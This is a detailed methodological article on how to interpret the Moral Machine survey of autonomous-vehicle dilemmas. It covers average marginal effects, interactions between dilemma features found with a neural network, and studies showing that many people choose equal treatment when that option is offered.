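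The experiment assigned policy positions without regard to party, so two thirds of its fictional Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Of the 296 actual Republican legislators whom the reanalysis classified, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. The original analysis had found no effect of gender for congressional candidates. When de la Cuesta and colleagues averaged over profiles that resembled real members of Congress, being a woman lowered a candidate's support by 1.98 points with the Republican mix of profiles and raised it by 5.69 points with the Democratic mix. For presidential candidates, using realistic profiles made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

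Those two figures are less certain than they look. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the original answers, assumed it was correct, and used it to simulate the experiment they would have preferred to run. When they reweighted the original answers directly, the pattern was similar but the margins of error were much wider. For both offices together, the effect was −2.87 points with the Republican mix and +2.84 with the Democratic one, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. The original experiment had included too few realistic candidates to support firm conclusions about them. It is fair to conclude that an average near zero can combine opposite effects, but the estimates of those effects are not precise to within a point or two.

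The reanalysis also showed that correcting one obvious attribute does not easily fix the problem. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the original estimate and the one for Democratic congressional candidates. The rest came from many small contributions, including 1.6 points from candidates' positions on security policy.

When no real-world mix is available, researchers can try several invented ones. De la Cuesta and colleagues did this with a study by Peterson, who had found that voters rely less on party labels when they know more about the candidates. Peterson's design showed each additional detail about half the time. De la Cuesta's team compared this with settings where voters see each detail 20% or 80% of the time. They attributed the weaker influence of party labels mainly to two details, the candidates' positions on abortion and deficit spending.

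The Moral Machine has no natural target distribution either. Awad and colleagues admit in their supplement that uneven distributions such as the site's mix of legal statuses "do not reflect distributions in reality, and thus are not defensible". Their equal weights remove the effect of that arbitrary mix, but not of other features of the dilemmas, such as how often the age dilemmas involved children and how many extra lives were at stake in the dilemmas about numbers.

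The supplement also gives separate estimates for each legal status, for passengers and pedestrians, and for staying on course and swerving. Readers can use these to try out other weights, but only for one of these features at a time. Testing whether the effects depend on several features together requires methods for finding interactions.

### Are the three preferences building blocks?

The *Nature* paper calls its three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics and infers that there would be "strong public agreement" with programming cars to sacrifice the few to save the many. In an interview for Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*, Edmond Awad said these three were the ones people "seem to approve of the most", and described the main preferences as "to some degree universally agreed upon". These are claims about how many people agree, which an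 AMCE does not measure directly.

The average effect does, however, set a minimum for the share of visitors who lean towards the young. Those visitors might spare the young every time, while everyone else spares them at most half the time. If a share *s* of visitors lean towards the young, the young therefore survive in at most *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of the age dilemmas. The actual figure was 74.5%, so at least 49% of visitors must lean towards the young, if each counts in proportion to the number of age dilemmas they judged. This minimum equals the AMCE when the two levels of an attribute always face each other.

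The minimum is higher still for sparing humans and for saving more lives, since both have larger AMCEs. The AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course implies only that at least 6% of visitors prefer it, and in principle up to 94% could lean slightly towards swerving. The three leading preferences are therefore much less vulnerable than the weaker ones to the kind of reversal in the gender example.

But 49% is a long way from universal agreement, and the true share could be anywhere from there to 100%. Three imaginary populations, all with an AMCE of 0.49 for age, show how much this leaves open. The last three columns give the answers one would expect from visitors who each judge two similar age dilemmas:

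| Population | Lean towards the young | Spare the young twice | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spares the young 74.5% of the time | 100% | 55.5% | 38% | 6.5% |
| 74.5% always spare the young, the rest always the older group | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |
| 49% always spare the young, the rest choose at random | 49% | 61.75% | 25.5% | 12.75% |

Everyone in the first population would at least mildly support a rule that favours the young. In the second, a quarter of the public would consistently oppose it, and in the third, about half would have no preference. A government worried about a backlash would want to know which of these populations it governs.

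No demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences, but this finding compares group averages, so it doesn't show whether people within a group agree. If 74.5% of men and 74.5% of women always spared the young, and everyone else always spared the older group, both sexes would have an AMCE of 0.49. The analysis would find no difference between the sexes, even though about a quarter of each disagreed with the rest.

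The direction of the three preferences holds up as a description of visitors' choices, and the figures for humans and for more lives are large enough to imply that at least about half of visitors lean the same way. A different mix of dilemmas could change how the preferences rank, but not their directions, as long as each effect is positive in every kind of dilemma. Finding out whether nearly everyone shares the preferences would require individual-level data.

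Each complete Moral Machine session contains two age dilemmas, so one could count how many visitors spared the young twice, once or never, and compare the result with patterns like those in the table. This would give a rough idea of how much people differ, without classifying anyone. The estimate would be rough because the two dilemmas usually involve different characters and situations, and because careless clicking also produces mixed answers.

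Working out the exact share of people with each preference is much harder, and the AMCE's defenders consider it infeasible with as few answers per person as a typical conjoint study collects. Someone who spares women 55% of the time would spare the men in both of two gender dilemmas about 20% of the time, and would then look like a firm supporter of men. Identifying the direction of such a weak preference with 95% reliability takes about 270 dilemmas, or 135 Moral Machine sessions. Strong preferences take far fewer dilemmas to identify, since a person who spares men 95% of the time will usually do so in the first one.

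Researchers have nevertheless begun to estimate individual effects. PoliSciData's *How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments* summarises a procedure that produces a separate estimate for each respondent. The rationale is that comparing the AMCEs of subgroups misses much of the variation in a population. Since 2024, political scientists and statisticians have also published machine-learning methods for detecting differences between respondents. These methods can partly make up for short sessions by using data from similar respondents, but the estimates then depend on assumptions about who is similar. Estimating the AMCE does not require those assumptions.

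Asking people directly is simpler, and the AMCE's defenders recommend it for finding out how many people favour an attribute. According to Awad and colleagues' supplement, the Moral Machine did this in an optional survey, where visitors used sliders to rate their own preferences on all nine attributes. Since the published AMCEs come from the choices alone, the sliders offer a separate way to count how many people favour the young, and by how much. One weakness is that visitors reached the sliders only after judging 13 dilemmas, and another is that some had already seen a summary comparing their choices with everyone else's. But the site randomly varied whether the survey came before or after that summary, so a reanalysis could check whether seeing it changed the answers.

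## Whether the features of a dilemma act independently

Many moral rules have exceptions. Someone might spare a child unless the child is crossing illegally, or put humans before pets unless the human is a criminal. The Moral Machine's nine headline figures don't show such exceptions, because each AMCE averages over all the situations where its attribute appeared. That average can hide an interaction effect, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another.

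### How two averages can hide a rule

Imagine a survey in which four pedestrians each face the same opponent, an ordinary adult. The table gives the share of respondents who spare the pedestrian:

| | Crossing legally | Crossing illegally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Elderly person | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 40% | |

On average, being young raises a person's chance of being saved by 30 percentage points, and crossing legally raises it by another 30. A reader who knew only these two effects and the overall average of 55% would probably add them up, which gives 85% for the child on green, 55% for the child on red, 55% for the elderly person on green and 25% for the elderly person on red. These rates have the same averages as the table but imply different preferences. In the table, youth adds 60 points on green and nothing on red, so the interaction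 effect is 60 points. Most respondents sacrifice the child on red, although adding the averages predicts that most would save the child.

An interaction between features in the percentages doesn't prove that anyone follows a conditional rule. Suppose 60% of respondents give a pedestrian one point for being young and one for crossing legally, and spare only those with two points. The other 40% always spare the pedestrian. Youth then raises the share of respondents who spare a legal crosser from 40% to 100%, but leaves it at 40% for an illegal crosser, although nobody's score for youth depends on the traffic light. Whether features interact therefore depends partly on whether one looks at the percentages or the scores behind them.

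### What the original splits could detect

Awad and colleagues looked for interactions between features, using separate estimates in their supplement for staying and swerving, passengers and pedestrians, and each legal status.

Splitting the data between staying and swerving could hardly have revealed a difference between the two effects, because every dilemma has one group on each side of the split. The effects must match whatever visitors choose, apart from small differences caused by the weighting. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* reports results for dilemmas without signals between a man and a woman. Visitors spared a woman in the car's path 51% of the time and a man in its path 19% of the time, which gave women an advantage of 32 points. A woman in the other lane survived whenever the visitor let the man in the car's path die, which was 81% of the time, and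 a man in the other lane survived 49% of the time, so women again had an advantage of 32 points.

The same arithmetic limits the other two splits. When two groups of pedestrians have opposite lights, the effect of age must be the same among those on green as among those on red. Passengers always face pedestrians, so a difference between them in the effect of age can come only from the dilemmas with two groups of pedestrians. The legality split is still useful for comparing roads with signals to roads without them. The rates in Agrawal's supplement allow this comparison for three pairs of pedestrians:

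| Pair | Effect without signals | Effect with one on green and one on red |
|---|---|---|
| Boy over elderly man | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Woman over man | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Male athlete over large man | 0.27 | 0.10 |

All six effects are positive, but signals reduce the two weaker preferences, those based on gender and fitness, by about two thirds and the preference for the boy by less than a quarter. The obvious explanation is that many visitors decide by the light when there is one, so gender and fitness affect fewer decisions.

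Nine attributes form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, but the splits in the supplement cover only 20 of the pairs and none of the groups. Of the 16 missing pairs, 15 combine two character attributes, such as age and number of lives, which the site seldom set against each other. The splits also can't show whether people treat a jaywalker differently when the car would have to swerve to save them, or whether it matters that a jaywalking child is with an adult.

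### A neural network as a guide

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths searched for these more complicated patterns in the site's 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Each dilemma can be described with 42 numbers: how many of each of the 20 characters are on each side, which way the car is heading, and what the signal shows. These form 11,480 groups of three, too many to examine by hand. Significance tests don't help much to narrow them down, because with 15 million answers even a trivial interaction is statistically significant.

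The researchers started with a simple choice model that gives each side a score. The score is the sum of the characters' values, with one penalty if the pedestrians are crossing illegally and another if the car must swerve to save them. The model uses an S-shaped curve to predict the share of visitors who spare a side from its lead over the other side. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The model has 22 weights and no interactions, so a girl adds the same amount to the score whoever is with her, and the penalty for crossing illegally is the same for a girl as for an executive.

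They then trained a neural network on the same information, with more than 3,000 adjustable parameters and no preset rule for combining the inputs. They trained both models on about 80% of the dilemmas and used them to predict the answers to the rest. The network did worse than the choice model when trained on little data but better once it had enough. It had evidently picked up regularities that a sum of 22 weights could not express.

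To find out what these were, the team looked for dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added a feature for it to the choice model. They repeated this four times. They call the procedure scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

It might seem more natural to compare the choice model with what visitors actually chose. The difficulty is that part of any gap between a model and the data is noise:

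**Average squared gap between model and answers = average squared gap between model and truth + noise variance**

In a dataset with many thousands of dilemmas, the largest gaps between the choice model's predictions and the data are likely to be those where the noise was greatest. Comparing the model with the network instead replaces this noise with the network's errors, which shrink as the training data grow. Once those errors matter less than the noise, comparing the model with the network is a better way to find the model's mistakes. The researchers could not observe this point directly, so they assumed they had reached it when the network began to predict better than the choice model.

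In the dilemma with the largest raw gap between prediction and data, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% let the four people die, while the choice model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The team found 44 closely similar dilemmas, and in each of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents let the people die. A sample of 649 is too large for chance to explain the result, so a technical fault or automated clicking seems more likely. In either case, it would have been a mistake to add a rule to the model to explain it.

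Because the network learns from similar dilemmas, it could also smooth away a real difference in how visitors treated one unusual scene.

### What the simple model got wrong

The choice model and the network disagreed most about dilemmas with a person crossing on red in the car's path and an animal crossing on green in the other lane. The choice model adds up a weight for each feature, and the penalties for jaywalking and swerving together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In the dilemma with the largest disagreement, it predicted that 70% of visitors would let the person die, but only 30% did. It also predicted that 64% would sacrifice a jaywalking girl in the car's path to save an elderly woman, but only 34% did.

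The researchers therefore added a bonus for humans in any dilemma between humans and animals, and another for the young in any dilemma between young and old. They did the same for the site's other four character contrasts. Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations with the signal and the direction of the car. The share of held-out answers that each version predicted correctly rose slowly:

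| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for jaywalking and swerving only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both together (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| With the six character contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

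The last row is an upper limit for any model that doesn't know who is answering. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would still be wrong for about a fifth of the decisions, because visitors disagreed with one another. The true limit is probably a little lower, since the researchers calculated this figure on the same answers it was meant to predict, which inflates it for dilemmas that few people saw.

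They also tried a brute-force alternative, giving a statistical model the 22 original features and their two- and three-way combinations, then repeatedly deleting those whose effect could plausibly be zero. The resulting model predicted about 75.8% of answers, slightly fewer than the simple model with six contrasts. It did worse because it couldn't capture the contrast "humans on one side, animals on the other", which depends on every character in the scene. The researchers estimate that expressing this contrast in raw character counts requires an interaction of at least twenty variables, and the search only included interactions of up to three.

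### Three interactions and their replications

The procedure can still lead researchers to mistake a quirk of the data for a moral principle, especially because people chose the new features by looking at errors. The team therefore tested three of its discoveries in preregistered experiments with 2,086 paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Criminals hardly benefited from the preference for humans over animals. When the choice was between a dog and a man crossing on red in the car's path, visitors to the Moral Machine saved an ordinary man 66% of the time and a criminal 37% of the time. The paid participants saved both more often, at 81% and 63%. Across all the situations tested, the paid participants saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than homeless, elderly or ordinary men. The researchers interpret this as dehumanization, though some participants may simply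 have thought that criminals deserved less protection.

Another concerned children who cross illegally. Visitors to the site spared a boy over an elderly man at these rates when the boy's side was in the car's path:

| | Boy's side on green | Boy's side on red |
|---|---|---|
| Boy against elderly man | 88% | 64% |
| Boy and adult against elderly man and adult | 88% | 52% |

An additive model predicts no difference between the two rows, because the extra adults cancel out. There was no difference on a green light, but on a red light the boy's side did 12 points worse with an adult present. The S-shaped curve can't explain this, since the gap between the scores is the same in both rows. The researchers suggest that people excuse a child who doesn't know better but blame a group that includes an adult.

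The replication produced weaker results. The team predicted a difference in four comparisons and found a significant one in three, with gaps of 5 to 8 points where the site's data had shown 11 to 13. They also predicted no difference in eight comparisons and were right about seven. The paper's text describes a greater penalty when an adult was present, as on the site, but the column headings in the supplementary table imply the reverse. The headings are probably a mistake, but the effect still needs a clearer replication.

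The last finding was that the effect of having no signal at a crossing depended on who was in the car's path. A woman in the car's path was spared 51% of the time, close to the 50% midpoint between her rates when crossing on green and on red. A man in the car's path was spared only 19% of the time, although his midpoint was 39%. The same pattern appeared with athletes and large people. The researchers conjecture that visitors looked for a reason to sacrifice the person they valued less, and took standing in front of the car as a sign of fault.

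The S-shaped curve could produce some of this pattern without any such reasoning, because averaging over green and red pulls a low percentage towards 50%. But the effect would be too small to explain most of the difference. If the signal were worth one point, close to its fitted weight in the brute-force model, a man spared 19% of the time without a signal would have a halfway point of about 23%. All eight predictions in the follow-up experiment came true, although the gap for men shrank from 20 percentage points to 11.

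These patterns come from pooled answers and may not hold for any individual respondent. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) presents a model that could help distinguish pooled patterns from individual ones, because it sorts respondents into clusters and estimates pairwise interactions separately for each cluster.

### Other models of the same choices

An earlier model, from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), replaced the site's 20 characters with abstract features such as "female", "elderly" and "non-human". It scored an outcome by adding up the visitor's personal weights for these features. Because 13 answers are too few to learn much about one person, the researchers assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, cluster around a shared norm. This let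 them use other visitors' answers to help estimate each visitor's weights.

The team tested the model on 130,000 decisions by 10,000 visitors. It learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. It did better than versions without personal weights and a version that treated each visitor in isolation. The model also captured some of the difficulty of the dilemmas, since 1,727 American visitors took longer over those where its prediction was close to 50%.

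The model allows for correlations between weights, so it can learn that people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women. But each person's score is still a plain sum, so the model has no interactions between features and can't express a condition such as "unless the child is crossing illegally". Unlike pooled models, it takes into account who is answering, so their 80.4% limit doesn't apply to it.

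Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questioned the assumption that personal weights follow a bell curve around a group norm, which makes the model treat extreme views as rare. An adapted version of the model predicted 82% of choices in a German virtual-reality driving study that 201 people completed. That figure isn't comparable with those above because the German dilemmas involved only a few kinds of characters, all male. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared Kim's type of model with a neural network on simulated Moral Machine visitors. The network outperformed the simpler model when the simulated visitors departed from that model's assumptions. This confirms that wrong assumptions hurt performance, but a simulation can't show whether real visitors depart from those assumptions.

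ConjointNet, the neural network from Zhang and colleagues, appears to show a much larger benefit from interactions. On 15,224,624 decisions between groups of pedestrians, its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 71.9% for a conventional conjoint model. Its area under the curve (the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "swerve" answer above a randomly chosen "stay" answer) was 0.850, compared with 0.779 for the conventional model.

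However, the conventional model's two scores are identical to those of Agrawal's model with character values only, which ignores both the signal and the need to swerve. ConjointNet had that information, so much of its seven-point gain could come from those two facts without any interaction between features. The gain is 3.3 points over the 22-weight model and 2.1 points over Agrawal's final model.

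Even the smaller gain is uncertain because the two teams divided their data differently. Agrawal and colleagues kept each dilemma in either the training or the test data. Zhang and colleagues describe a split of roughly 70 to 30 but don't mention such a rule. If answers to the same dilemma ended up in both parts, the network could have partly memorized what people chose. In a second test, of people's preferences between two cars, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.8%, but the area under the curve rose only from 0.659 to 0.661, so the network was hardly better at ranking the choices. The team also didn't identify specific moral interactions, and it left the problem of presenting them to future work.

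### Testing whether an attribute matters at all

Prediction is an indirect way to look for interactions. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) introduced a formal test of whether an attribute affects people's choices in any way, including in combination with other attributes.

The test first fits a flexible model with interactions and condenses what the model has learned about the attribute into one number. It then redraws the attribute at random under the experiment's rules, keeping the answers and all other attributes fixed, so any link between the redrawn attribute and the answers is due to chance. After many redraws, the researcher checks how often chance alone produces a number as large as the original. The resulting p-value is valid even if the model describes people's decisions poorly.

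Ham and colleagues applied the test to a survey in which 1,396 Americans chose between immigrants. The AMCEs gave no significant evidence that respondents distinguished Mexicans from Europeans (p = 0.27), but the new test did (p = 0.042). They also reanalyzed Ono and Burden's election experiment, where the average effect of gender on support for congressional candidates was close to zero. The conventional test gave a p-value of 0.93, or 0.40 after allowing for the candidate's party, while the new test gave about 0.03. The strongest interactions involved the candidate's gender and party together with the respondent's own party or interest in politics. This fits the reanalysis by de la Cuesta and colleagues, in which the effect of gender changed direction depending on the mix of Republican and Democratic profiles.

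A p-value of 0.03 or 0.042 is modest evidence, and the test doesn't measure the size or direction of an effect. In simulations, it was about 20 percentage points more likely than the AMCE to detect an attribute that worked largely through interactions, and about 3 points less likely when there were no interactions. That makes it useful for surveys of about a thousand people. With the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions, it would probably show that every attribute matters in some way, so the size of the interactions is more informative.

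### Do any of the headline preferences fail?

Visitors favored the children in every comparison between children and elderly people in Agrawal's supplement. They spared a child alone at least 64% of the time, even when the child was crossing on red in the path of the car. When each side also included an adult, the figure fell as low as 52%, close to a tie. The average visitor usually spared even a jaywalking child, so "Spare the child unless the child crosses illegally" describes that visitor poorly.

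The criminal is the one real exception to the preference for humans over pets. Visitors to the site chose the dog over the criminal in three of the six situations and split evenly in a fourth. The paid participants preferred the criminal in all six, so the reversal may be specific to the site's visitors. Homeless, elderly and ordinary men were each chosen over the dog at least 61% of the time in every situation. The follow-up experiments did not test the preference for saving more lives.

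The weaker preferences are more easily reversed. On roads without signals, visitors spared an athlete in the car's path only 45% or 46% of the time, depending on sex, when the alternative was to swerve into a large person. When the large person was in the car's path, visitors spared the athlete about 80% of the time. They favoured the athlete on average, but most wouldn't swerve into the large person to save the athlete. A small preference for athletes and a slightly larger one for staying on course would produce this result without any interaction between the two.

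Interactions between features therefore do not change the direction of the main averages, and they add little to overall accuracy. Replacing 22 independent weights with the full set of combinations increased the share of decisions predicted correctly by 1.2 percentage points, or about 180,000 of 15.2 million. But the simpler model's errors are concentrated in particular scenes. In some dilemmas between a jaywalking pedestrian and an animal crossing on green, it was off by more than 40 points and chose the side that most visitors rejected. The nine published averages contain less information than the 22 weights, and a car that added up those averages to make a decision could make the same kind of mistake.

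## What happens when people may choose equal treatment

Most Moral Machine preferences keep the same direction when interactions are taken into account, but every analysis of the site's decisions depends on its forced choice between two groups. Someone who wants cars to favour women and someone who wants cars to ignore gender could both choose the same picture, and researchers cannot use the data to distinguish them.

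Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this design made people appear to prefer unequal treatment. They ran three studies to find out what people choose when they can also choose equal treatment.

### The same question with a third answer

For Study 1, Bigman and Gray recruited quasi-representative samples online and analysed the answers of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They asked one question for each of eight attributes, leaving out the choice between humans and pets. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to make forced choices, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

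In the forced version, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available as a third option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other attribute except the number of lives, including age, where 77.3% chose it.

The two results for gender are compatible. People were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so both groups should hold roughly the same views. At least 87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6% of people would therefore save the women if forced to choose, but would rather treat men and women equally if allowed.

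Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed an attention check. One check asked whether equal treatment had been among the options, so the correct answer depended on which version people saw, and excluding those who got it wrong can make the two groups less comparable. But the exclusions can't explain a result this large. Even if all 647 had been in the second group and had chosen to save one sex, 64% of that group would still have favoured equality.

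### Does the forced version match the Moral Machine?

Bigman and Gray write that their forced-choice results "closely match the global effects" of the Moral Machine, which they take as support for their simpler method. The direction matches for gender, as both groups of respondents favoured women.

The survey found a much stronger preference for sparing women than Awad and colleagues did. In their *Nature* chart, the effect of gender is about 0.12. Setting 2*p* − 1 equal to 0.12 gives *p* = 0.56, so visitors spared the women in about 56% of gender dilemmas, compared with 87.7% in the survey. To match the survey, the effect would have to be 0.754, well above the 0.49 for age.

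One reason for the gap is that Moral Machine visitors could also decide by the traffic light or the car's direction, whereas the survey question gave people only gender to consider.

The 87.7% is also a share of people, since each survey participant answered the gender question once, while the 56% is a share of choices. If 87.7% of visitors spared women in 58% of dilemmas and the other 12.3% spared them in 42%, women would be spared in 56% of dilemmas overall. The two figures could therefore both be accurate, but the survey doesn't replicate the size of the Moral Machine effect. Bigman and Gray's main argument rests instead on the comparison between their own two randomly formed groups.

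### The missing word "kill"

In their reply, Awad and colleagues accept that the way researchers measure preferences can change the answers, but they object to the wording of the third option. The first two options mention killing one group to save the other. The third is to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" and doesn't mention that anyone will die. They point out that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

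Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this problem. In Study 2, 843 Americans could choose a car that decides whom to save without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

Comparing the two studies, Awad and colleagues found that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions (misprinted in *Nature* as a decrease "by 16 percentage points to 27%"). Age was one of these questions, with support falling from 77.3% to 61.1%. Support for equality on gender fell by only about five points.

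The new wording may not explain the whole fall. Study 1 combined Americans and Britons from the recruitment site Prolific, while Study 2 used only Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and nobody randomly assigned people to a wording. Still, the objection puts the result for lawfulness in doubt and makes the result for age less certain. It does little to weaken the results for gender, fitness and status.

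Study 3 avoided the disputed wording by asking 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would use only structural features, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car has to swerve. The other would also use personal features, such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the choices. But because the second car combined several personal features, someone who wanted to protect children would also have had to accept discrimination by gender and status. The result is therefore better evidence of what people think of that combination than of what they think about using age.

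### What visitors did with the sliders

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the optional sliders on which Moral Machine visitors rated their own preferences. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant valuing both equally. The midpoint had no verbal label, so this method avoided the dispute about the word "kill". In their reply, Awad and colleagues report the final positions for 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

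For four attributes, the answers clearly favored one side, and equality was not the most common answer. Visitors wanted to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. These had also been strong preferences in the dilemmas.

Equal treatment was the most common answer for another four comparisons: women or men, fit or large people, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. All four preferences had been weak in the dilemmas.

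Social status was the exception. Visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in their choices, but on the sliders they most often chose to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues interpret the choices as evidence of an implicit bias that the same people would probably not want a car to act on. Many visitors may instead have had no wish to favour executives but needed some way to break a tie. Either way, an official who relied on the published effect would overestimate public support for discrimination by status.

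The method has a serious weakness. The site started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. A visitor who had saved the younger group in both age dilemmas would presumably have found the slider set well towards the baby's side. If they left it there out of haste or politeness, the data would record an explicit preference for the young. People who adjust a given starting value also tend to adjust it too little. Both tendencies make the slider answers match the dilemma choices more closely than they should.

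Almost all users (99%) moved at least one of the nine sliders, but that gives little reassurance about any particular one. The number who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so for one attribute about two thirds of users left the site's estimate unchanged. Awad and colleagues therefore also charted only the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. This is a better test, but it leaves out anyone who wanted equality and found the slider already in the middle, and it can't correct for people who moved a slider only part of the way.

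The slider's starting positions would have helped produce the agreement on age, humans, numbers and legality, so that agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The result for status is more credible because the starting positions would have worked against it. Many users must have had to drag the slider away from the executive to reach the middle.

### What equal treatment would mean on the road

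Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equality" covers two separate questions: whether personal characteristics should influence the car's decision, and what should settle it if they do not. Suppose a car must hit either a woman in its path or a man beside the road. If it always stays on course, the woman dies and the man lives. That rule ignores gender but doesn't give the two the same chance of survival, whereas a random draw would.

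The three researchers asked 102 people about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each participant saw all three dilemmas with three versions of the third option, which made the car stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The table shows how often people chose the impartial option:

| By rule | | By dilemma | |
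|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 76.1% | Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Choose at random | 67.0% | Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Alternate | 61.1% | Child or elderly person | 41.2% |

The third option in the published example of the alternating rule mentions killing both people. Support for ignoring gender nevertheless remained close to 90% across the three rules, which makes it hard to attribute Bigman and Gray's result for gender to a missing word. The result for age changed much more, as only 41.2% chose to ignore age and the other 58.8% wanted to save the young. With 102 participants, these figures are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 77.3%. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the result changed because they named a concrete rule, whereas Bigman and Gray left "equally" undefined.

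Paulo and colleagues also discuss 2021 experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, in which people were more morally outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that chose at random. This held even when the victims did not belong to the group the participant favoured. Paulo and colleagues think a random draw appeals to people because it is impartial. Their own results fit this, as participants liked staying on course even more than a random draw.

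Equal treatment has less appeal when more lives are at stake on one side. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about a car that could kill one bystander, kill two, or make a random draw between these outcomes. Of these respondents, 67.6% chose to save the two and 30.6% preferred the draw. In a second scenario, 372 people decided which of two hospital patients should get the only available specialist. One patient was aged 50 with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was aged 59 with an 85% chance. In this case, 51.1% chose a draw, possibly because it was unclear which choice would do more good.

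The same researchers also tested whether people choose differently when the consequences are real. In a laboratory in Germany, students could cancel the earnings of one person or of two others, or let a computer choose at random. The random draw was chosen by 34.6% of 52 students when the money was hypothetical and by 46% of 50 students when it was real. With groups this small, the increase could easily be chance, but the experiment gives no sign that people support random choice only when nothing is at stake. A separate group of 72 students rated the morality of each decision, and half gave the highest score to the random draw.

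### Could visitors have expressed equality anyway?

Awad and colleagues also defend the original design by arguing that visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided based on the traffic light or the car's direction. If millions had done so, they argue, age would have come last among the nine attributes.

The surveys allow a rough check. Suppose that everyone who would choose equal treatment ignored the attribute on the Moral Machine, while everyone else always acted on it and favoured the same side. The first group would contribute nothing to the AMCE, so the AMCE could be no larger than the second group's share of the population. For age in Study 1, for example, the limit is 1 − 0.773 = 0.227. The limits for the three surveys are:

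| Survey | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, Study 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Bigman and Gray, Study 2 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Effect on the Moral Machine | 0.49 | about 0.12 |

In five of the six cases, the observed effect is above the limit. Moral Machine visitors may have cared less about equality than the survey participants did. But if the two populations were similar, many people who would have preferred equal treatment must have favoured the young or the women when the site did not let them choose it.

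Even an effect of zero would have been hard to interpret. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some moral demands apply to a rule as a whole and cannot be split into separate cases. For example, someone may want a car to spare men and women equally often over many accidents. That person can accept either answer in any single dilemma, because equal treatment depends on what the car does in all the others, so their answers could look exactly like those of someone who doesn't care.

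Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases can't reveal the strongest preferences of this kind, even to a researcher who knows such preferences may exist. Adding more visitors would not have solved the problem. Bigman and Gray's survey had a better chance of detecting a demand for equality because it asked how cars should be programmed in general.

### Other ways to change the answers

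The Moral Machine also had visitors judge as uninvolved observers with unlimited time. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) varied both conditions in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, using a dilemma between one passenger and one pedestrian. Among 609 Americans, 32.4% sacrificed the pedestrian when they imagined being the passenger, and 22.8% did so when they imagined being the pedestrian. The difference reappeared in three further experiments but was too uncertain to confirm in two others.

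The time limit made a bigger difference. People who had about five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those who had up to 30 seconds. Most people still saved the pedestrian under every condition, so these changes affected the size of the preference but not its direction.

Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, combined time pressure and changes of perspective with more realistic pictures and a "no preference" button. They concluded that such changes alter the outcomes, and urged caution in applying any of these surveys to policy. Their button is not quite the same as an equality option, because someone who insists that cars must ignore gender has a strong preference about the rule and might hesitate to press a button that suggests indifference.

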